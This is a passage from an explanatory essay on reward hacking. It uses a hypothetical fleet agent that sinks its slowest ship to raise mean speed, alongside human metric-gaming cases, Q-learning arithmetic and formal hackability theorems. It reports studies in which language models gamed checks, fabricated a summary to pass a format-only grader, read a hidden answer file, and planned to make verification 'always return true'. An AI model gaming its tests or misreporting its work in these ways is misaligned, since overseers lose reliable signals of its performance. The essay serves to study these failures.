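People have also improved averages this way, or been accused of it. Germany's state-owned railway, Deutsche Bahn, calculates its punctuality rate only from "performed" runs, so cancelling a late train keeps it from lowering the rate. In 2025 the magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that managers had cancelled long-distance trains for this reason. IamExpat's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* gives the example of an express from Munich to Hamburg on September 16. The company blamed a staff shortage, but the magazine said internal chats showed that the aim was better punctuality. NPR's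 *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025) reports a statement in which the company denied embellishing its data.

Leaving cancelled trains out of the count could have raised Deutsche Bahn's long-distance punctuality rate by about 2.5 percentage points in 2024. Official figures in Logan (2025), *4 percent of Deutsche Bahn trains cancelled in 2024*, show that 4 percent of long-distance trains were cancelled that year, up from 1 percent in 2019, and that 62.5 percent were on time. If 96 of every 100 scheduled trains ran, and 62.5 percent of those were punctual, then 60 arrived on time. Counting the cancelled trains as failures would therefore lower the rate to 60 percent. Many cancellations must have had ordinary causes, so deliberate ones could account for only part of the difference. Punctuality still fell to 60.1 percent in 2025, from 74.4 percent ten years earlier, according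 to Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026).

The same arithmetic applies to university retention rates. American universities report how many of their first-year students return for a second year, and the figure affects their place in college rankings. Only students enrolled on a certain date count, so those who leave earlier don't lower the figure. In August 2015, Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, wrote in an email that he wanted 20 to 25 people to leave by that year's date, September 25, and that this would "boost our retention 4-5%". The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, obtained the email and published it in *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*.

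In a hypothetical class of 500 students, 400 return, so retention is 80 percent. If 25 of the other 100 leave before the count, the same 400 return out of 475, and retention rises to 84.2 percent.

A professor, Greg Murry, objected that the university couldn't tell who would fail and might remove students who would have made it. By Murry's account, Newman answered that there would be "some collateral damage". In the invented class, retention rises even if 19 of the 25 students sent away would have returned, because removing any group with a return rate below the 80 percent average raises the rate for the rest.

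The plan failed because nobody supplied the names, even after the university extended the deadline by a week. It needed help from people who could see what the number was for and refused, whereas the fleet agent can fire without anyone's consent. Newman later denied that the goal was ever to "kick out" struggling students, and the chairman of the university's board called the newspaper's account grossly inaccurate. WBEZ's *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment* describes the plan more mildly, as an invitation to leave early with a refund.

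English secondary schools provide the most evidence. Their league tables count only pupils enrolled at a school in January of Year 11, the final year of compulsory secondary schooling, so a weak pupil who leaves in December no longer lowers the school's results. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, recalculated the tables for pupils who finished in 2015, dividing each pupil's results among their schools in proportion to the time spent at each. One school's pass rate fell from 61 percent to 44, and the rates of 125 schools fell by five percentage points or more. The average fall was 1.6 points.

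That school might not have scored 44 percent if everyone had stayed, because leaving may have harmed the pupils' results. A large difference also doesn't prove that a school pushed anyone out. The researchers concluded that this had happened in some cases, but they declined to name schools because they couldn't determine the circumstances from the data alone.

*Off-rolling* (2019), by the schools inspectorate Ofsted, identified about 340 schools with exceptional pupil movements two years running. These schools made up 11 percent of secondary schools but accounted for 22 percent of the 20,000 pupils who left between Years 10 and 11. Ofsted thought the movements deserved further examination but that some could be legitimate.

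More recent figures point to a problem in a small number of schools. FFT Education Datalab looked at pupils who were in Year 7, the first year of secondary school, in January 2020, and found 24 schools where the year group had shrunk by more than a quarter by its final year. Some were close to specialist colleges that admit pupils at 14, which would explain part of the loss. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) recalculated the progress scores of 3,134 schools to include everyone who had started there, counting pupils with no recorded results as having achieved nothing. Most scores barely changed, but ten schools' scores fell by at least half a grade per subject, and 22 schools' scores rose by a similar margin.

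The researchers also tried weighting pupils by the number of terms they had spent at a school. They warned that this could still give some schools a reason to lose pupils, since a pupil who left sooner would count for less.

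## How a learning agent finds the exploit

Sinking a slow ship raises the fleet's average speed, but an agent won't necessarily learn to do it. It learns this only if some action can lead to a ship sinking, the simulator leaves sunken ships out of the average, the agent tries that action during training, and the later gain in reward outweighs the immediate drop.

The exploit fails if any of these conditions is missing. Without guns, the agent can't fire on E, although it might still sink it by steering it onto rocks. If the simulator keeps a sunken ship in the average at a speed of zero, losing E lowers the mean from 22 knots to 20, and training makes the agent less likely to fire on E. If the agent never fires on its own ships, it never learns that sinking one can raise its reward. And if the fleet must stop for an hour to sink E and the voyage ends an hour later, the agent gives up a reward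 of 22 to gain 3.

An exploit missing from the simulator may still exist at sea. If the designers never programmed damage, shells pass harmlessly through ships, and the agent can't learn in simulation that sinking its slowest ships increases its reward. It could start to learn this if training continued with real ships.

### The choice between sailing and sinking

A small decision problem shows exactly when sinking a ship gains more reward than it loses. The state is the set of ships afloat, and each hour the agent chooses between two actions. "Sail" earns a reward equal to the mean speed of those ships. "Sink the slowest" removes one ship and earns nothing for that hour, because the fleet stops to fire. Once only A is left, the agent can only sail. The voyage continues indefinitely.

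A reward of m every hour forever has a return of m/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At 0.9, sailing with all five ships is therefore worth 22/0.1, or 220. If the agent sinks E first, it earns 25 an hour from the second hour on. The one-hour delay multiplies the return by 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 250 = 225. If the agent first sinks k ships, and the rest have a mean speed of mₖ, then

return = γᵏ × mₖ/(1 − γ)

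| Ships sunk first | Mean speed afterwards (knots) | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 220 | 2,200 |
| E | 25 | 225 | 2,475 |
| E, D | 27.3 | 221.4 | 2,679 |
| E, D, C | 29 | 211.4 | 2,814 |
| E, D, C, B | 30 | 196.8 | 2,882 |

With the same ships, guns and reward rule, the best policy sinks one ship at a discount factor of 0.9 and four at 0.99.

Sinking E increases the agent's discounted return when γ × 25 is greater than 22, so the discount factor γ must be above 22/25, or 0.88. For each later sinking, the threshold is again the old mean speed divided by the new one: about 0.915 for D, 0.943 for C and 0.967 for B. The thresholds rise because each sinking raises the mean speed by less than the one before and gives up an hour at a higher mean speed.

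### Learning what a sinking is worth

The agent doesn't start with this table and has to estimate the values from experience. One standard method is Q-learning. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it would get by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step it updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

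Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. When α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from its old value to the reward plus the discounted value of the new state.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, the agent values the four-ship state at 250, and it has sailed with all five ships long enough for its estimate of "sail" to settle at 220. Its estimate of "sink" starts at 0. Each time the agent sinks E, it receives no reward but reaches a state worth 250, so its estimate of "sink" moves halfway towards 0.9 × 250, or 225. The estimate rises to 112.5, 168.8, 196.9, 210.9, 218.0 and then 221.5. The sixth update takes it past 220, and from then on the agent rates sinking E above sailing.

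The agent can sink E only once per voyage, so this takes six voyages, and on each one it must choose the action it currently rates lower. Designers build in exploration so that it sometimes does. Under a common rule, the agent picks an action at random 10 percent of the time and its highest-rated action otherwise. With two actions, it would sink a ship in about 5 percent of hours. Without exploration, an agent that began with both estimates at zero and happened to sail first would never sink anything, because "sail" would already have the higher estimate.

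The example makes the exploit easier to learn by assuming that the agent already knows what four ships are worth. The agent can learn that only by sinking E and then sailing with four ships. If the estimates for the four-ship state also started at zero, the first sinking would leave the estimate for "sink" at zero. At the same learning rate, the agent would need 75 hours of sailing with four ships before it valued that state highly enough for sinking E to look worthwhile.

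Some agents can learn this without repeatedly sinking their own ships. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes model-free agents, such as Q-learners, which learn only the value of actions, from model-based agents, which learn how the environment behaves and use that knowledge to plan. A model-based agent might see E sink after a collision and notice that the average rose. If it also knew what guns do to enemy ships, it could plan to sink E without having fired on one of its own ships before.

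### Longer horizons

Short voyages can hide an exploit that lowers reward at first and raises it later. Suppose every voyage lasts a fixed number of hours and later rewards count in full. Over eight hours, sailing with all five ships earns 8 × 22 = 176, while sinking E first earns 7 × 25 = 175. Over nine hours, the totals are 198 and 200. Sinking D as well increases the total for voyages of at least 13 hours, sinking C too for at least 20, and sinking B too for at least 34.

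A staff that trained and tested its agent on eight-hour voyages would therefore see every ship arrive. If the staff then retrained the agent on two-day voyages, they could lose four ships. An agent already trained on long voyages would probably reveal the exploit even in a short test, because it sinks ships at the start.

The discount factor can hide an exploit in the same way, and its effect is easy to misjudge. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends calculating how many steps it takes for discounting to shrink a reward to a tenth of its value. The answer is about 22 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 229 with 0.99. For a self-driving car that acts ten times a second, 229 steps is about 23 seconds, but for a fleet that receives orders once an hour, it is about nine and a half days.

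Knox also distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one in the learning algorithm, which can be set lower to keep learning stable. An engineer might later raise the algorithm's factor from 0.9 to 0.99 as a technical improvement. In the fleet example, this would change the best policy from sinking one ship to sinking four, even though the reward stayed the same.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect of the horizon in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera pointed at the hole ended the task when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one of two boxes and then push both into the hole, earning the reward twice. An agent optimised one step at a time, guided by a supervisor's approval of each step, did the job as intended. As the researchers lengthened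 the horizon, the agent began to block the camera. They calculated the best policy directly, so the change didn't depend on whether the agent found the trick by chance.

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that aren't worth taking separately. Sinking E is also multi-step hacking if it takes an hour. If it took no time and the agent received the new average at once, it would be single-step hacking, and even an agent that cared only about the next reward would choose an average of 25 over 22.

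### More exploration and greater skill

In the two-action problem, the agent soon tries sinking by chance. A real fleet agent would choose from a huge number of orders, and an untrained one might sink E on only one voyage in a thousand. The six updates would then take about 6,000 voyages.

The same issue arises in training language models, where developers often have a model attempt each problem many times and reinforce the attempts that score above average. If 1 attempt in 100 uses an exploit, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of including it, and a batch of 64 has a 47 percent chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming problems with flawed tests. In one version, the model could make the test easier by supplying its own test function. They found that with more attempts per problem, hacks could reach half of all attempts sooner.

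How often a model hacks before training does not reliably predict when hacking will take over. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as specification. Deng and colleagues cite it as evidence that the starting rate is somewhat informative, but in their own runs, models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point. Chance also affected the timing. When they used five runs to predict the typical timing in five others with identical settings, the error averaged 24 percent.

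An exploit also competes with honest ways of earning reward. Deng and colleagues found that agents trained on easy problems first began hacking sooner than agents trained in many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, and because few honest attempts at those succeed, a hack has less competition.

An agent can give up on an exploit that fails at first, then return to it later. In coding experiments described in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. Researchers who checked only during the middle period might have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

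In the fleet example, an agent would learn to sink E only if it were skilled enough for the attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds with probability p. At a discount factor of 0.9, an attempt is worth 0.9 × [250p + 220(1 − p)], which is more than 220 only if p is above 0.81. At 0.99, the required success rate falls to about 7 percent, so a longer horizon can make even unreliable attempts worthwhile.

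Capability includes more than marksmanship. Pan and colleagues define an agent's "optimization power" as the range of policies it can effectively search, which depends on the size of its model, the length of training, and how finely it can observe and act. An agent that can't tell its ships apart, or can only command the whole fleet at once, can't learn to single out E. Better sensors or finer control would improve its seamanship but also allow it to learn the exploit.

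Agents sometimes fail to learn exploits even when researchers want them to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The models hacked less than the researchers had expected, and the researchers suspect that these models tend not to apply hacking learned on one problem to others. Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 models, but hacking became dominant, perhaps because every problem within each of their environments had the same loophole.

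Tests can also miss an exploit that an agent is about to adopt. After five sinkings, the Q-learner values "sink" at 218 and "sail" at 220. If the staff turns off exploration and tests it then, the agent will bring every ship home, although one more update would change its behaviour. Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that direct probes of what a model had learned about its flawed reward gave about 40 training steps' warning of a rise in hacking, and helped to predict later hacking even when the model still rarely hacked.

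### Agents that can reason about the score

A language model might find the exploit without first learning from any sinkings. If its instructions defined its score as the mean speed of the ships still afloat, it could work out that losing E would raise the mean, and sink E on the first voyage.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) records this kind of behaviour in an office task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

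Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. But every model had at least one task on which more reasoning reduced gaming. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model may know that a navy would object to losing a ship, so thinking for longer could lead it either to the exploit or to a reason not to use it.

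A language model can reason its way to an exploit that doesn't work. If the simulator counts a sunken ship's speed as zero, a Q-learner will find that sinking ship E lowers its reward. A language model that had read only a loose description of the score might sink it anyway.

Language models can also learn by trial without further training, if they remember earlier attempts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. Three of the five models used the file in at least some runs, often only after several games. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Nobody trained the models between games, so the repetition must have come from what they remembered.

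A model can also think of an exploit through reasoning instead of stumbling on it at random, and training reinforces the attempt if it earns a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One proposes to get past a check with the words "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found signs of a lasting effect in four pairs of open models. In each pair, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often.

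## When a proxy reward can be exploited: the formal results

Sinking E raises the fleet's mean speed but lowers the number of ships that arrive. Skalse and colleagues gave a general definition of this kind of conflict. Two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable over that set.

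Suppose the staff wants as many ships as possible to arrive, and the agent has only two policies: bringing in all five ships at an average of 22 knots, or sinking E and bringing in the other four at 25. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy, average speed, but lowers the number of ships that arrive, so the two rewards are hackable.

A proxy reward can omit something the owner values and still be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot's owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen, because a robot that scores higher under it never cleans fewer rooms in total. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen.

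### When the agent can act at random

The robot in that example makes a fixed choice of rooms. Most learning agents choose their actions with some probability, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers the set of all policies, including random ones. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

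For example, suppose the staff pays a bonus of 1 if all five ships arrive and nothing otherwise. The agent can bring in all five, sink E and bring in four, or lose the whole fleet. The bonus is the same for four ships as for none, but it never reverses the staff's ranking. Now suppose the agent can also toss a coin at departure to decide whether to bring in all five or lose them all. On average, the coin toss earns half a bonus and delivers 2.5 ships, while always sinking E earns no bonus and delivers four. The coin toss scores higher under the bonus but lower by the staff's count, so the two rewards are now hackable.

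The proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each policy is therefore a point and each reward a direction, and the return grows as the point moves in that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When the set of policies extends in every direction around the starting point, a small enough step ends at another available policy, and the two policies form a reversed pair.

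The theorem applies to any set of policies with a little room of this kind. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

In a finite set of policies, the step may end at a point where there is no policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such sets, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the true reward's direction towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so at the first tie the new reward no longer distinguishes two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it hasn't reversed any ranking. The bonus for a complete fleet is a reward of this kind, as long as the agent can't randomize.

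*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies a small gap in this second theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. This is always the case when there are only two policies, such as keeping E and sinking it. A reward that ties the two is trivial, so every non-trivial reward either matches the staff's preference or reverses it. Even where the corrected theorem applies, it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and mean speed may not be one.

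### Banning the sinking

Removing policies can remove the conflict. In the earlier decision problem, where the agent could only sail or sink the slowest ship, an agent that didn't randomise effectively had five policies, which differed in how many ships it sank before only sailing from then on. If the agent can't sink ships, it has only one policy, so there can't be a reversed pair.

A real fleet agent would still choose courses and speeds, so it could raise its mean speed by circling at full speed and never arriving. Mean speed therefore remains hackable after the ban, and the theorem still applies to the smaller set of policies. However, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) proves that a hard constraint can guarantee a minimum level of true performance, though the proof covers only one small simulated environment.

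### Whether training finds the exploit

The definition does not depend on training. Even if an agent never learns to sink E, the two rewards are still hackable over any set of policies that includes sinking it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and note that Pan and colleagues found hacking in five of the nine settings they tested.

The definition also applies regardless of the size of the harm. A proxy that reversed the ranking of two policies whose arrival times differed by a minute would count as hackable, just like one that lost the staff four ships. The definition also covers conflicts that nobody need worry about, such as when a policy with a low proxy score happens to do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition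 arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting reversals by how likely they are to come up in training.

### How much damage a proxy can do

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that designers have some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the base policy, and pick a proxy that tracks what they want under that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

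One of their test cases resembles the fleet example. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward depends on total commuting time. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Similarly, a fleet's mean speed is a fair guide to arrival time under human captains because they don't sink their own ships to raise it.

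Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on an agent's true reward that depends on how far it departs from the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, then calculated the exact worst case among all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, which makes theirs the strongest bound available from the correlation alone:

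change in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation, g is the agent's gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. The changes in proxy and true reward are both in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the fleet's mean speed under human captains has a standard deviation of 2 knots. The captains have occasionally scuttled E, so they spend 1 percent of their time with only the other four ships. An agent that always sinks E but otherwise sails as they do gains about 3 knots, so g is 1.5. Apart from the hour of firing, it spends all its time in conditions that the captains meet 1 percent of the time, so χ² is 99. The bound is 1.2 − 5.9, or −4.7, so the staff could end up to 4.7 standard deviations worse off. An agent that merely favours the captains' faster habits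 might have a g of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25. Its bound is 0.32 − 0.18, or +0.14, which guarantees a small improvement.

An agent trained to raise this bound, rather than speed alone, would therefore leave E afloat. But the guarantee covers only actions the base policy sometimes takes. If the captains never sink a ship, their voyages contain no evidence about the harm a sinking does, and χ² is infinite for an agent that sinks one.

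χ² compares visits to states as well as actions. This matters because, on a 100-hour voyage, an agent could sink E in the first hour and give the same orders as a captain for the other 99, yet spend nearly the whole voyage with four ships. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising differences in actions alone can't, in general, guarantee a minimum true reward. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of penalty. For a chatbot that gives a single response, it is equivalent to one that also compares states.

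In the traffic simulator, where a score closer to zero is better, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280 and agents trained on speed alone had −57,380. Agents trained with a χ² penalty on visits had −1,150, not far from the −930 of agents trained directly on the true reward. Those results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward, as a naval staff would not.

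A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping optimisation early. In every experiment the rule prevented the true reward from falling, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For certain methods that select among a language model's responses, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy's weight increases, though this result alone doesn't determine where that point is.

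The effect of extreme optimisation depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the difference between the proxy and the goal as an error. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest scores still yields good outcomes. As extreme errors become relatively more common, choosing the highest scores becomes useless and eventually harmful. Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal. That assumption is wrong for the fleet, because mean speed is most misleading when ships are being lost. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption and found that the kind of effect stays the same when extremely good outcomes and extreme errors are both rare.

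An imperfect simulator can mislead an agent even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same kind of reversal is almost unavoidable in this case, but short horizons keep it small. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the staff will tolerate reversals worth up to one hour's maximum reward. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is then safe up to 1 + 1/√δ hours, where δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities. With an error of 1 percent, the limit is 11 hours, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A discount factor of 0.99 would require an error of about 0.01 percent. If shells pass harmlessly through simulated ships but always sink real ones, δ is 1 and the limit is two hours.

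### Speed as a means and as an end

The staff wants speed only because it gets the fleet to its destination sooner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding such a means for its own sake, even slightly, can produce the worst possible result.

The example has three states. An agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state, the means, which gives a reward of −1 for every step it stays. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always keep moving.

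In fleet terms, the common state could be waiting in port for a mission, the means could be a day of fast steaming, and the goal could be an arrival. Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100, so that the fleet waits 100 days on average. A full cycle then averages 102 days and earns a true reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose the staff's proxy gives a reward of 5 for a day of fast steaming instead of −1. The full cycle earns a proxy reward of 105, or about 1.03 a day, but a fleet that steams forever without arriving earns 5 a day. That fleet's true reward is −1 a day, the lowest the example allows.

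Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by treating a proxy as a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, which is the later reward that state is expected to lead to. By that measure, the fleet's proxy is only slightly wrong, at about 94 percent true reward and 6 percent value. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the best policy under the proxy stays at the means forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

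The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can't return often to high-reward states and can stay in, or keep returning to, states that help it reach them but earn well below the average themselves. If the wait in port averaged only five days, then under the same proxy the full cycle would earn 105 in seven days, or 15 a day, and the fleet would complete its missions.

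Designers sometimes reward progress deliberately, to speed up learning. The confusion can also arise when an agent learns its reward from people's choices. Officers comparing two short clips of a voyage would probably favour the faster fleet because they expect it to arrive sooner, but a standard learning method would treat their choice as a preference for speed itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people choose between single steps this way, the method can learn each state's value instead of its reward. They cite an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

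The theorem directly explains the fleet that circles at full speed, since arriving would stop its rewards. Sinking E also requires an action that raises the means (speed) by damaging the end (arrivals), and the three-state example has no such action. If the staff rewarded only arrivals, and rewarded earlier ones more, the agent would still benefit from speed, but only on voyages that it finished.

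## What trained agents have done

The experiment closest to the fleet example used a traffic simulation like the one in which Laidlaw and colleagues' cars blocked the on-ramps. Pan and colleagues also wanted short commutes, but they rewarded high average velocity. Agents with small neural networks merged their self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks left their cars stopped on the ramp, which raised the average velocity but lengthened the average commute.

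This trick can work even if stopped cars count as zero in the average. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If that car merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average is 28.6. The same is true of a fleet that has to stay together. The five ships in convoy all sail at 10 knots. If E sinks, the other four sail at 18, and the average rises to 14.4 even with E counted as zero.

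### Nine flawed rewards

The merging cars were one of nine cases. For each, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and a flawed proxy, and trained agents on the proxy. They also trained agents to set social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas, to give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and to fly a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts flaws in reward functions into three kinds. In a misweighting error, the reward covers the right concerns but gets their relative importance wrong. In an ontological error, it measures the wrong quantity, such as velocity instead of commute time. In a scope error, it measures too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

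| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
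| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The fleet's reward contains an ontological error because it measures speed instead of prompt arrival, and steaming in circles exploits this. It also contains a scope error because it covers only the ships still afloat. Sinking ship E exploits the scope error when each ship sails at its own speed.

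The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply at the size where agents switched to a different strategy. One of these strategies was stopping the cars on the ramp. Smaller agents let the cars merge normally, so testing only those agents would have given little warning of the change.

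Making agents more capable in other ways could also lower their true reward. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, it earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In *Riverraid*, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the same flawed proxy had done no harm when only the network's size changed.

The researchers chose these flaws deliberately, so five cases out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. It is also debatable whether some of the five are failures. The insulin agent reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the researchers had defined the true reward as the cost to a patient who was short of money. The larger epidemic agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It counted as a failure only because the public might resent strict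 rules before many people were visibly ill. The cars stuck on the ramp are a clearer failure.

In most cases of hacking, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, but in the merging simulation the proxy, average velocity, was negatively correlated with it. The researchers measured this on the agents' own driving, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found average speed a reasonable guide for normal driving.

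Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted agent. They tested three detectors on the merging agents trained for velocity, whose fault would have been obvious to a person watching the ramp. The detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

### A boat race on screen and in text

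OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an earlier case, the boat-racing agent that learned to play the game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race and included the game in a benchmark for racing agents.

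The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a later set of tests, include a small grid version of the boat race. An agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these grids to text and tested four language models on them, with 100 episodes per model. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, went around for a while and then began stepping onto an arrow and straight back off it. It noted in its reasoning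 that it had been oscillating, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger Chinese model, completed laps and earned a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum, compared with about 13 for GPT-5-mini.

These first results are weaker evidence of gaming than they may seem, because the prompts didn't mention the goal, and a model can't knowingly depart from a goal it has to guess. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Some of the models also earned little visible reward, so they were playing badly rather than gaming the test. In a different grid, where a tile could shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for not avoiding the tile, but only because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

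Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 in visible reward on the boat race by stepping back and forth, but their hidden score was near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 by completing laps, so the two strategies earned nearly the same visible reward, and the models settled on the one they found first. In the fleet example, by contrast, the exploit earns more than sailing properly.

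A second grid had a short route through a penalised square, but the penalty applied only when a supervisor was present. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to take the short route and earned about 40 in visible reward and 25 in hidden score. Encouraging the models to explore delayed this but didn't prevent it. Showing them more of their own past moves or giving them more precise feedback on each step didn't prevent it either.

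### Language models that went after the score

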